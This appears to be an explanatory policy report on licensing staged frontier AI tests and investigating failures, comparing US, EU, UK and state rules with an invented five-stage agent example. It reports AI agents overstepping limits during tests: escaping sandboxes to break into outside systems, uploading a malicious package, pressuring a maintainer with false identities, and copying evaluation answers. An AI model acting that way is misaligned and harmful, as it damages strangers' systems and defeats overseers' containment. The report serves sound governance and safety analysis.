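# Licensing Staged Tests of Frontier AI Systems and Investigating Their Failures

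## What a staged test is, and what a licence and an investigation add

A staged test of a frontier AI system is a trial that a developer runs in steps. Each step gives the system more capability, more access to tools and networks, or more people to interact with, and somebody decides before each step whether it may begin. A frontier AI system is one of the most capable AI models of its time, together with the tools and safeguards around it. Many now work as agents, carrying out tasks through a series of actions in a browser, a terminal or an account, often with nobody watching each action.

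Other industries have tested dangerous things in stages for decades. A new drug goes to a few dozen volunteers before it goes to thousands, and a new aircraft flies with a test pilot long before it flies with passengers. In both cases a public authority has to agree before the test starts. When an aircraft crashes, the cause is investigated by a body that has no power to punish anyone. In 2026, AI agents under test got into other people's computers, which made it a practical question whether tests of frontier AI also need a licence beforehand and an investigation after a failure.

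### What counts as a test

Testing starts during training. In a training run, the developer gives the model tasks, scores the results and adjusts the model so that it scores better. When the tasks require a terminal or a browser, an unfinished agent is already acting on real software, so the run is a test of that agent even if nobody calls it one.

An evaluation of dangerous capabilities tests what damage a model could do, so that the developer knows which safeguards the model needs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a common kind, the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model gets a made-up scenario and has to break into another machine to find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs these evaluations without the filters and monitoring it puts on released models, to measure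 what the underlying model can do. Safety during the test then depends almost entirely on containment, the technical and physical limits that keep a test's effects inside its intended boundary.

Internal deployment is the next stage, and the one outsiders know least about. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define it as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect the most advanced systems to exist inside companies first, and some never to be released. They add that these internal systems may have different safeguards and wider permissions than a customer version would.

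A limited outside trial lets a chosen group of people outside the company use the system, and general release opens it to any customer. General release also counts as a test because, as *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) points out, a much larger group of users, with new tools and techniques, can bring out capabilities that earlier assessments missed. The paper suggests that developers repeat a light version of the risk assessment after release, for instance every three months.

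Any of these tests can itself do harm. In July 2026 Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during evaluations that should have had no internet access. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and reached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI (2026) later explained that the pre-release model in that case was an internal prototype it never meant to release, so a check at release would have missed it.

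### An invented test in five stages

In this invented example, a company has built an agent that maintains software for small businesses. The agent reads a fault report, writes a fix, tries it out and installs it. The company plans to test the agent in five stages.

| Stage | What the agent can reach | Whom a failure could affect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sealed simulation | Copies of business software on machines with no outside connection | Nobody outside the company, as long as the seal holds |
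| 2. Internal use with logged tools | The company's own code and accounts, with a record of every action | Staff, and anyone who relies on the company's systems |
| 3. Filtered internet access | An approved list of websites, through a monitored gateway | The owners of those sites, and strangers if the filter fails |
| 4. 500 outside users | Whatever systems those users connect | The users, who agreed to the trial, and their customers, who did not |
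| 5. General release | Whatever systems any customer connects | The public |

A hold point separates each stage from the next. This is an engineering term for a point that a programme may not pass until a named person or body agrees.

How strict a regulator is at a hold point should depend on the size of the possible harm, its reversibility and the test's exposure. Size matters because the same lapse can do very different amounts of damage. Reversibility is separate from size, and means how fully and quickly somebody can undo the effects, and at what cost. A mistake in a draft e-mail takes a second to correct, but it can't be taken back once the e-mail has gone to the whole office. Exposure is the number of people and outside systems that the test can affect, and whether they agreed to it. A learner driver is no more skilled in an empty car park than on a busy high street, but driving on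 the high street puts pedestrians at risk without their agreement.

The table shows exposure rising with each stage, as a developer would hope, but actual tests may not follow that pattern. The Anthropic evaluations should have been stage 1 exercises, but a misunderstanding with an outside partner left the machines online, exposing strangers to a risk that belongs to a much later stage. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that four companies disclosed roughly 30 unauthorised actions during training or evaluation between July and October 2026, and that about half reached an outside party, none of whom was training or evaluating an agent at the time. The author co-founded Mitiga, a security company, and sells protection against such incidents, so the count deserves some caution. Even if the share were much lower, the people in the right-hand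 column of the table could not assume that an early-stage test will not affect them.

Reversibility also affects which older industries are good precedents. *AI Behind Closed Doors* surveys experimental aircraft, nuclear reactor research, drugs and medical devices, but gives most of its attention to dangerous biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides, because these come closest to AI in how fast, how widely and how irreversibly they can spread. A stolen AI model is a file, and its owner cannot recall the copies. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on control over the pace of frontier AI, makes the broader point that older forms of oversight developed around dangers that were slower, stayed within one country, and could be described in advance and mostly undone. That is a reason to borrow from those industries selectively and to check which assumptions each rule depends on.

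### What a licence adds

A licence is permission that a public authority gives in advance, with conditions, and without which the test is unlawful. Several weaker arrangements resemble it. Under a notification rule, for example, the invented company about to start stage 3 could tell the authority that the agent is going online and open the connection the same afternoon. If it needed a licence, it would have to wait for the authority's decision and, if the test is approved, follow conditions that might include a shorter list of websites or a person on watch overnight.

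An auditor compares what a company does with a standard and reports the differences, and the company may continue testing while it reads the report. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), a proposal for machine-readable permits, argues that audits and model cards (the fact sheets that developers publish with their models) describe a system but do not establish whether it may operate in a given place, for a given purpose and under given conditions. Certification goes a little further because the certifier declares that the company or product meets the standard. Anderljung and colleagues still group voluntary certification with self-regulation, because a company can operate without a certificate.

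Whether a scheme is a licence depends less on its name than on whether a test may lawfully begin before the authority approves it. In the United States, an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone may test it, so the certificate works as a licence. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of governance capacity, puts approval, licensing and filing requirements under a single indicator, so a jurisdiction that only requires developers to file papers could meet it as easily as one that makes them wait for approval.

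That question also separates a licence from a power to block. The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* describes a draft under which the US government could stop the release of a model if it found an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI beyond human control. Under such a law, the release goes ahead unless the government acts, whereas a test that needs a licence can't start until the authority grants one. Much of the disagreement about licensing is about this default, because whoever has to act first needs the evidence first, and the developer holds nearly all the evidence about a new model. A licence requires the developer to show that the test is acceptably safe, instead of leaving the government to prove danger from the outside. The drawback is that a slow or understaffed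 authority can hold up harmless work by not answering.

A duty to test falls between an audit and a licence. The *AI Threat Prevention Act*, proposed on 4 December 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys the systems it covers. Such a duty is close to a licence if the results need an authority's approval, and otherwise close to an audit.

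Companies can set hold points for themselves. On 16 October 2026 the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for training and testing advanced agents, with work from CAISSI, the NIST centre that evaluates advanced AI. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that one practice is to carry out a structured risk assessment before a training run, an evaluation or a deployment, and to start or resume only when the organisation's leadership is satisfied. Under this practice, the company that wants to pass the hold point also decides whether it may.

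### What a safety investigation adds

Developers test a model before release because, as Anthropic puts it, they do not yet know what it is capable of. An authority that licenses such a test therefore decides when it knows least about the model. Some licensed tests will go wrong as a result, even if the developer keeps to every condition, and an investigation is then needed to find out why.

A safety investigation looks for an incident's causes and for ways to prevent a repeat. Enforcement, which can start from the same incident, establishes whether somebody broke a rule and what the penalty should be. Anthropic, which speaks of a "blameless postmortem culture", listed measures that could have prevented its incidents: checking every route to the internet before the evaluations began, monitoring the logs live, and reading the records more closely afterwards. An enforcement lawyer would want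 to know which of the two companies left the connection open, while a safety investigator would probably care more that neither company noticed the incidents until late July, though the earliest dated from April.

The usual reason for keeping these inquiries apart is that engineers who expect their employer to be fined will talk to a lawyer before they talk to an investigator. Punishment is still possible, but someone else handles it. An inquiry also needs to be independent, and one that assigns no blame may not be. Anthropic was examining its own conduct when it judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment (how far the model's aims match what its developer wants). A company has an obvious interest in which of those conclusions is reached, though Anthropic's judgement may well be right, and it was in talks with METR, an independent evaluation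 organisation, about an outside review.

The agencies' October practices define a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set. The agencies write "super intelligence" for advanced AI, so their full term is "SI control incident". They define a near miss as an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

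Neither definition requires any damage. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes tests run in July by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body. Agents took unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no harm from any of the runs. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the figure is weak evidence of how often released products misbehave, but an investigator would still learn a lot from a case like the malicious code attempt.

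The word "uninstructed" is harder to apply. It excludes actions that an attacker brought about, for example by hiding commands in a web page that the agent reads. To the victim, these actions can look identical to uninstructed ones. Often nobody will know whether something was a control incident until somebody has traced its cause, so a rule that opens an investigation only after a confirmed control incident would often require the investigation's findings before it could begin.

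### Where the idea came from

Anderljung and colleagues worked out a proposal for licensing AI models in 2023, when the idea already had advocates in Washington. They cite Jason Matheny, then head of the research organisation RAND, who had called for a licensing regime. The paper's 24 listed contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though they state that not all of them endorsed every claim in it.

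The core proposal was a licence to deploy a frontier model widely. To keep it, the developer would have to keep showing that it complied with safety standards, much as a drug company may sell only properly tested drugs. The paper then considered a licence to develop such models, since thieves can steal a model before its release, companies blur the line between development and deployment by using models internally and trying them on small groups, and some models may never be meant for release. OpenAI's prototype made that last possibility more concrete when it turned up inside Hugging Face.

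The paper's precedents are experimental aircraft and the US Federal Select Agent Program, under which most people who hold certain dangerous germs and toxins must register, follow handling rules and submit to inspections. The paper raises the idea of licensing a particular test only for models that pose severe risks nobody can reliably reduce. It recommends keeping such models undeployed and adds that further experiments with them could need a regulator's approval.

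The same paper would reserve licences for the highest-risk activities, and it says that licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the danger. It also warns that rules written too early can lock in the wrong approach, that regulation can entrench the largest companies, and that an authority without enough experts can come to depend on the industry it oversees. Another concern is that regulation could burden safety research. This objection is stronger for tests than for releases, because a rule that delays an evaluation also delays the discovery of what the model can do.

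Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed phasing in regulation gradually. Developers would first notify the government of very large training runs. Later they would submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the run is acceptably safe. Eventually, each run might need regulators' approval before it starts, as rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments do, with a second decision at release. Belfield would identify these runs by how much computing they use, and expected the burden to be light because only a few companies can afford such runs and they carry out one or two a year.

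Anthropic's review in July covered 141,006 evaluation runs. No authority could approve that many one at a time, so a licence would have to cover a programme of tests, or a stage of one, and set conditions for all the runs inside it. Computing power would also be a poor way to decide which tests need a licence, because a finished model can do damage in an evaluation that uses a tiny fraction of the amount used to train it.

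In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had rules and a review process in place. *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide, 2026) reported that companies would then need authorisation to develop the models the Act covers and approval to deploy them, and that the bill was still in committee in November. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that month that the bill was gaining support as Democrats prepared to take control of Congress, but that nobody yet knew whether the party's moderates would vote for it.

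## What the law requires before a frontier AI test today

As of early December 2026, a frontier developer in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom can test a new model internally without permission from any AI regulator. The EU requires advance approval for one narrow class of real-world tests, but a frontier developer's internal tests will rarely fall into it. In the United States, none of the bills in Congress has become law, and the president's executive order rules out licensing, but the government has delayed at least one public release by asking the company to wait.

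### The US executive order

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The process also sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to the law firm McDermott's summary, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for how developers work with the government before releasing a model, with a deadline of 1 August according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026).

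Under the framework, the developer and the government work out together whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer gives the government access to it. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that selected "trusted partners" may also get access to help secure critical infrastructure. Because the benchmarks measure cyber capabilities, a model whose main danger is biological could stay below the threshold. Outsiders would also struggle to check which models are covered, since the process is classified.

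Accounts differ on when the government gets access to the model. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) puts it 30 days before the planned public release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes access for up to 30 days before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners. For the invented company with the software agent, the review would come before stage 5, general release, in JURIST's account, but could come before stage 4 in MeriTalk's if the first outside users count as trusted partners. Either way, the company could finish its sealed simulation, internal use and first internet tests before the government had access.

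The signed executive order does not set up an approval system like the one the FDA runs for new drugs, although some officials had compared the planned framework to an "FDA for AI". Tech Policy Press quotes a clause stating that nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* points out that the clause covers developing models as well as distributing them, so agencies can't use the order to require permission for a test. Congress could still require it by statute, which would override the order.

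As Latham & Watkins note, the order directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing existing criminal law against people who use AI to break into computers. Those offences generally require intent, so they fit a hacker better than a developer whose agent accidentally escaped a test. They also apply only after the break-in.

### Whether the voluntary review is a licence in practice

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the government now approves public releases in practice. It cites GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had planned to launch openly. OpenAI previewed the model to the government and then, at the government's request, released it first to a small group of trusted partners. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" when he announced it. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

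OpenAI entered stage 4 and stayed there until officials agreed to stage 5, as it would at a hold point. Others describe the arrangement similarly. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order voluntary in form but stresses the institutions it creates, including a government-managed review window. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, which argues for mandatory vetting, describes the result as ad hoc governance, in which the White House decides on releases through executive orders and export control directives. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) treats approval before release as the administration's existing approach.

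It is less clear that OpenAI legally needed permission. The GPT-5.6 episode shows only that one company went along with a request. OpenAI may have felt it had little choice, since a company that relies on the government's goodwill can lose a lot by refusing. The export control directives that Third Way mentions would be better evidence for the claim, because defying an export control is illegal. But export controls govern who may receive a technology, so they are a poor tool for deciding whether a company may run a test on its own machines.

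Informal approval also lacks much of what makes a licence workable. A licensing law would normally set out what the applicant has to show, how long the authority may take and how to appeal. A White House request need not include any of this, and the public can't tell what officials checked before they agreed. OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, though it presumably wanted a more orderly process than this.

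A review timed to a release also does not cover internal tests, such as the one that ended in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July, 13 days after the reported go-ahead.

### The White House Accord and the auditor deadline

On 29 September Trump signed an accord on AI with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary. The accord does not rule out later regulation but consists mostly of measures the companies take themselves, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. Trump called it "morally binding", according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, replied in October that moral authority was not enough, because a company that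 slows down for safety risks falling behind its competitors.

Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. This appears to set a deadline for the promise in the Accord. Like other audit duties, it doesn't require a developer to get permission at any point. A developer could go further and agree by contract not to begin certain kinds of test until the auditor consents. The auditor would then control a hold point, although the company would have chosen the auditor and could presumably end the contract.

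The deadline may still matter in practice, because a company that ignored it would risk displeasing the administration shortly before asking for its cooperation on a release. An auditor with access to only the finished model and its documents will learn little about how the company ran its tests.

### The EU's research exemption and Article 60

Article 2(8) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts research, testing and development on an AI system or model until the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. A developer can therefore run a dangerous-capability evaluation in a sealed laboratory without permission from any authority under the Act. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", so a developer can't avoid the rules by describing a public trial as research.

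The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or other simulated environment. The trial must aim to gather reliable data and to check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 60 sets out how to run such a trial for a high-risk system, which here means one intended for a use listed in one of the Act's annexes, such as hiring, credit scoring, exam marking or certain police work.

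Suppose a company has built software that ranks job applicants and wants to test it on real applicants at an employer in Lisbon. The company must write a test plan and submit it to Portugal's market surveillance authority, which enforces product rules. The authority must approve both the test and the plan. If it doesn't answer within 30 days, both count as approved, unless national law doesn't provide for tacit approval. The company must also register the test. It may run the test only for as long as necessary, up to a maximum of six months. It can extend the test once, by up to six more months, if it notifies the authority and explains why it needs more time.

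The applicants must give informed consent, and they may withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Law enforcement is an exception to the consent requirement, because asking for consent could defeat the purpose of the test. Qualified people must oversee the test, and someone must be able to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. If the ranking is faulty, the employer must be able to discard it and read the applications again.

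The EU already licenses tests of these systems, but a frontier developer's internal test will usually fall under the research exemption. The invented company's sealed simulation is clearly exempt. Stage 2 is less certain, because putting a system into service can include a company's first use of it for its own purposes, and the exemption may end once staff rely on the agent for real work. At stage 3 the agent acts on live websites, so the company would struggle to argue that it is testing in a laboratory.

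Even outside the exemption, the agent would not fall under Article 60, because maintaining ordinary business software is not on the list of high-risk uses. The company would therefore need no approval for stage 3 or stage 4. It would need approval if it gave the same agent a listed job, such as screening applicants, and tested it on real people. Whether the Act requires permission thus depends on the system's intended use, but the danger in an agent test comes largely from what the agent can access.

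Anthropic's evaluations probably would not have needed approval either. The definition of real-world testing depends on what the developer intends, and Anthropic intended to test its models in a simulation. A misconfigured connection exposed outsiders to the agents, but this did not make the evaluations the kind of trial that Article 60 describes.

The Act also has rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Providers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce serious risks, but they don't need any authority's approval before releasing a model. Their earliest duty is to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach 10^25 computing operations in training, which can happen well before release. A recital, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely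 internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

Article 60 is still the closest thing these jurisdictions have to a test licence, but two of its conditions would need to change to suit agents. The reversibility condition covers a system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. That works for a ranking, which has no effect until an employer acts on it. An agent, however, may already have installed a faulty update or sent a customer's data to a stranger, so a rule for agents would have to require that someone can undo the effects. The consent condition protects only trial participants, so it would not help the owner of an outside server that the agent reaches by mistake.

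### The United Kingdom

British law does not require frontier models to be tested before deployment. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported in August that the government had not committed to introducing such a requirement. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament on 8 July that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. He defended the voluntary system, under which Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had given the AI Security Institute access to recent core models before deployment.

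This access gives the institute information but no veto. A company can in principle release a model before the institute has finished, or stop cooperating. The government may reasonably hesitate to put the arrangement into law, but only as long as the leading developers keep taking part willingly.

A statute would also have to define what the institute tests. As eWeek points out, the law could cover only the underlying model, or the agent as it operates with tools, credentials and network access. If it covered only the model, a developer could give an agent far wider access after the test without needing another test.

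A law that required official testing before release, but set no conditions on the tests, would still leave outsiders exposed to risks from them. The institute is a government body, and it ran its July tests with internet access switched on. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions in those runs, 17 by agents using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by agents using GPT-5.6 Sol.

### California, New York and Illinois

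The three state laws require developers to plan and disclose, but none requires them to get a state agency's permission before a test. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as the core of all three.

California's law, SB 53, is the most specific about internal use. A large frontier developer must publish a framework explaining how it reviews risks and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. The framework must also cover the risk that a model used internally gets around the company's oversight. The developer makes the decision itself, so the invented company could begin stage 2 as soon as it was satisfied with its own review.

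The developer must publish a report on the new model before or at the time of deployment. Under SB 53, giving outsiders access to the model does not count as deployment if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. The report would therefore be due at stage 4 only if the 500 users were mainly using the agent rather than testing it.

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to AEI, New York and Illinois rely on the same main tools as California, so a developer that has met its disclosure duties in those two states can also go ahead with a test without waiting for the state to respond.

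### Three proposals in Congress

Hashim and colleagues compare three federal proposals that would go further. Schiff's MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act draft and the revised FRONTIER Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run a system of evaluations for advanced models. Each includes a power to block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place.

The MONITOR Act has the clearest permission requirement. A developer could not release an advanced model without approval, presumably from the new regulator, and independent verification organisations outside the government would do the testing. Schiff announced the bill on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues give no start date and do not mention internal deployment. If the approval applies only at release, the invented company could complete its first three stages without approval.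 Schiff had said in October that he wanted protocols and monitors to make sure models are safe during development, and a licence for release alone would only partly meet that aim.

The SAFE AI Act would start earlier, with tests before internal as well as external deployment. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November and the text of a discussion draft on 2 December, which Targeted News Service carried. Hashim and colleagues explain that the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to run the tests. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

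Under that draft, the invented company would have government testers on its premises before it let staff use the agent at stage 2. It is less clear whether the company would also need their permission, because a power to block is not the same as a licensing requirement. In Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Maloy says companies should show they have "done their homework" before their systems "go into wide use". Like a licence, this would put the burden of proof on the developer, but it would apply later than the draft's testing provisions.

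The draft would also let CAISI (or CAISSI), the NIST centre, require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research. These powers could affect a training run long before there was a model to release. Most of the provisions would take effect only after 18 months, but emergency halting powers would be available almost at once. Maloy is a Republican, which makes this the only one of the three proposals with sponsors from both parties.

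The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have a Commerce official license and oversee independent verification organisations rather than license individual tests, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A developer would have to publish a report on capabilities and risks before or when it deployed a new or substantially modified model. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from their models, including risks from internal use. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

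Scrutiny would depend on the company's size. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the July bill, explains that anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to provide transparency and incident reports. Companies above certain revenue and spending thresholds would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual independent audit. Only the largest companies, roughly five, would have to retain a licensed verification organisation for continuing assessment. A smaller company could therefore run a dangerous test with much less outside scrutiny.

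Representative Lori Trahan's November revision would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards. They mention no start date or rule on internal deployment in the revised version. The original bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July. On 26 November, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that Trahan had published a summary of the revision but no bill text, and that her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not signed on.

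MONITOR would therefore require permission late, while SAFE AI would bring in outside testers early but not clearly require permission. To license internal tests, a regulator would need to combine SAFE AI's early start with MONITOR's approval requirement. The Sanders and Casar bill in Congress comes closer to this, since companies would need authorisation to develop the models it covers.

Under the American AI Security Act, a narrower bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, developers would give the NSA access to a model before its first release and again after a substantial modification. MeriTalk reports that the NSA would have 30 days to examine the model, with a possible 30 more, and that deployment would generally depend on following the agency's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy the model. Article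 60 of the EU AI Act similarly treats an authority's silence as approval. Such a rule protects developers when an authority fails to act, but it would let models through unexamined if the authority were overworked. Third Way considers CAISI's $15 million budget too small for systematic assessments even now.

These proposals are unlikely to change the rules for tests in the next few weeks. The current Congress ends in early January, and any bill that has not passed by then would have to be reintroduced. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats for Democrats in the next Congress, too few to override a presidential veto without Republican votes. AP found no consensus in Congress on which core ideas should go into a final law.

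The table applies each regime to the invented company's five stages. It assumes the company has trained its own new frontier model and is large enough to fall under every regime. "Unclear" means the published descriptions of a proposal do not settle the point.

| Regime | 1. Sealed simulation | 2. Internal use | 3. Filtered internet | 4. 500 outside users | 5. General release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
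| US executive order | No requirement | No requirement | No requirement | Voluntary government access, on MeriTalk's account | Voluntary government access |
| White House Accord | Voluntary audit | Voluntary audit | Voluntary audit | Voluntary audit | Voluntary audit |
| EU AI Act | Exempt | Approval only for a listed high-risk use | Approval only for a listed high-risk use | Approval only for a listed high-risk use | Safety duties, but no approval for a general-purpose model |
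| United Kingdom | No requirement | No requirement | No requirement | No requirement | Voluntary testing beforehand |
| California, New York, Illinois | No approval | No approval; California requires a company framework for extensive internal use | Same as stage 2 | Disclosure, if the trial counts as deployment | Disclosure, no approval |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Approval, if the trial counts as release | Approval |
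| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government testers may work here | Government testing first | Unclear whether wider access needs a new test | Government testing first, with a power to block | Government testing first, with a power to block |
| FRONTIER Act (revision) | Unclear | Risk reports in the July version | Risk reports in the July version | Independent assessment; unclear whether it must come first | Independent assessment, with a power to block |

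## Deciding which tests need a licence

Current laws and bills mostly classify AI systems by intended use, training compute, developer size or the moment of release. These criteria reveal little about how dangerous a particular test is. A licensing scheme could instead sort tests into four grades. A developer could start an exempt test without telling anyone, as long as it kept records. For a notified test, it would have to tell the authority but could then start at once. For a licensed test, it would have to wait for approval. The authority could not approve a forbidden test under any conditions, at least until the science improved.

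Dangerous tests are rare and look much like the others. SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* reports that Anthropic's three incidents involved six of the about 141,000 runs in its July review. A test's grade therefore has to be based on what the developer can establish in advance about harm, reversibility and exposure.

### Harm

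A test's grade depends on the worst credible harm if the agent does something its operator did not intend and the containment fails. Escapes that look alike can cause very different amounts of harm. According to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026), a Greek news report, the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around the limits of a test environment and copied answers to the evaluation from the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI's models, by contrast, broke into Hugging Face after escaping.

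Developers can measure part of this with capability evaluations. OpenAI's models were working on ExploitGym, in which agents try to turn 898 real software flaws into working attacks. A high score means an escaped agent could do a lot of damage. However, the developer needs this score to grade the test and can get it only by running the test.

Until a new model has been scored, the authority can assume that it is at least as capable as its predecessor, and look at what the agent will be able to access. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) treats a capability's risk tier as dependent on context rather than fixed. It rates laboratory work by AI agents as high risk because the danger grows with the agent's autonomy, however sophisticated any single output may be. A test in which a model answers questions about laboratory methods could therefore fall in a different grade from one in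 which the same model operates the laboratory's robots. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes measuring autonomy more directly, by how rigidly an agent holds its preferences, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues a goal. The paper acknowledges that this proposal still needs testing on real agents.

Training compute is a reasonable way to choose which models to examine more closely. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used it this way in its first year because, as its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains, compute tends to rise with capability. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations serves a similar purpose. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) describes models above it as subject to adversarial testing and incident reporting.

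But regulators can't use compute to distinguish one test of a finished model from another, and it doesn't reflect cheap changes made to the model later. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, points out that extra tools can give a model dangerous capabilities, and that removing its safety training can cost as little as $200. Revenue is an even poorer guide to harm, because a start-up with no sales can give a powerful agent the passwords to a hospital's network.

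### Reversibility

A developer can measure reversibility by rehearsing recovery. Before the test, engineers break a copy of the system on purpose, restore it, and record the time and cost. They can also search the logs of earlier tests for actions that are hard to undo, which success rates don't show. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) compares a coding agent that fails through a small syntax error with one that fails by deleting a whole branch (a separate line of work in a code repository). An evaluation that records only success or failure gives both agents the same score.

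An operator cannot rehearse some effects because they occur on other people's machines. In such cases, the authority can ask whether the effects could leave the systems the operator controls, and whether they could spread from there. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software, and the package reached 15 systems before PyPI removed it. The removal prevented more downloads but did not delete the package from the systems that already had it. In another incident, a model got into a company's database and reached several hundred rows. The company could change its passwords, but it could not undo the disclosure.

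Neither compute nor revenue measures how much irreversible harm a test could do. A small model with permission to send payments can do more irreversible harm than a very large model that only writes drafts. A large developer can afford to compensate its victims, which is an argument for considering revenue when setting insurance requirements, but compensation cannot recover a stolen model.

Fist, Khan and colleagues argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that government should intervene only in AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm. They are writing about automated AI research, and their criterion is sensible for the strictest controls. It would be too narrow as the only trigger for a test licence, because a developer would not need a licence for tests that repeatedly broke into strangers' systems, as long as the damage could be repaired each time.

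### Exposure

If an agent can reach only an approved list of addresses, the developer can count the systems on the list and ask their owners for consent. The US agencies' October practices recommend a strict list, with a monitored gateway, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. On the open internet, the developer cannot make a useful count in advance. One of Anthropic's research models scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it broke into one organisation's application. An authority should therefore treat open internet access as exposing everyone who is online.

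Complaints from victims are a poor substitute for a count of those affected, because victims may not notice a test. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that two of the affected organisations Anthropic reached had noticed nothing until they were told. They could not have refused the test and had no reason to defend themselves against it.

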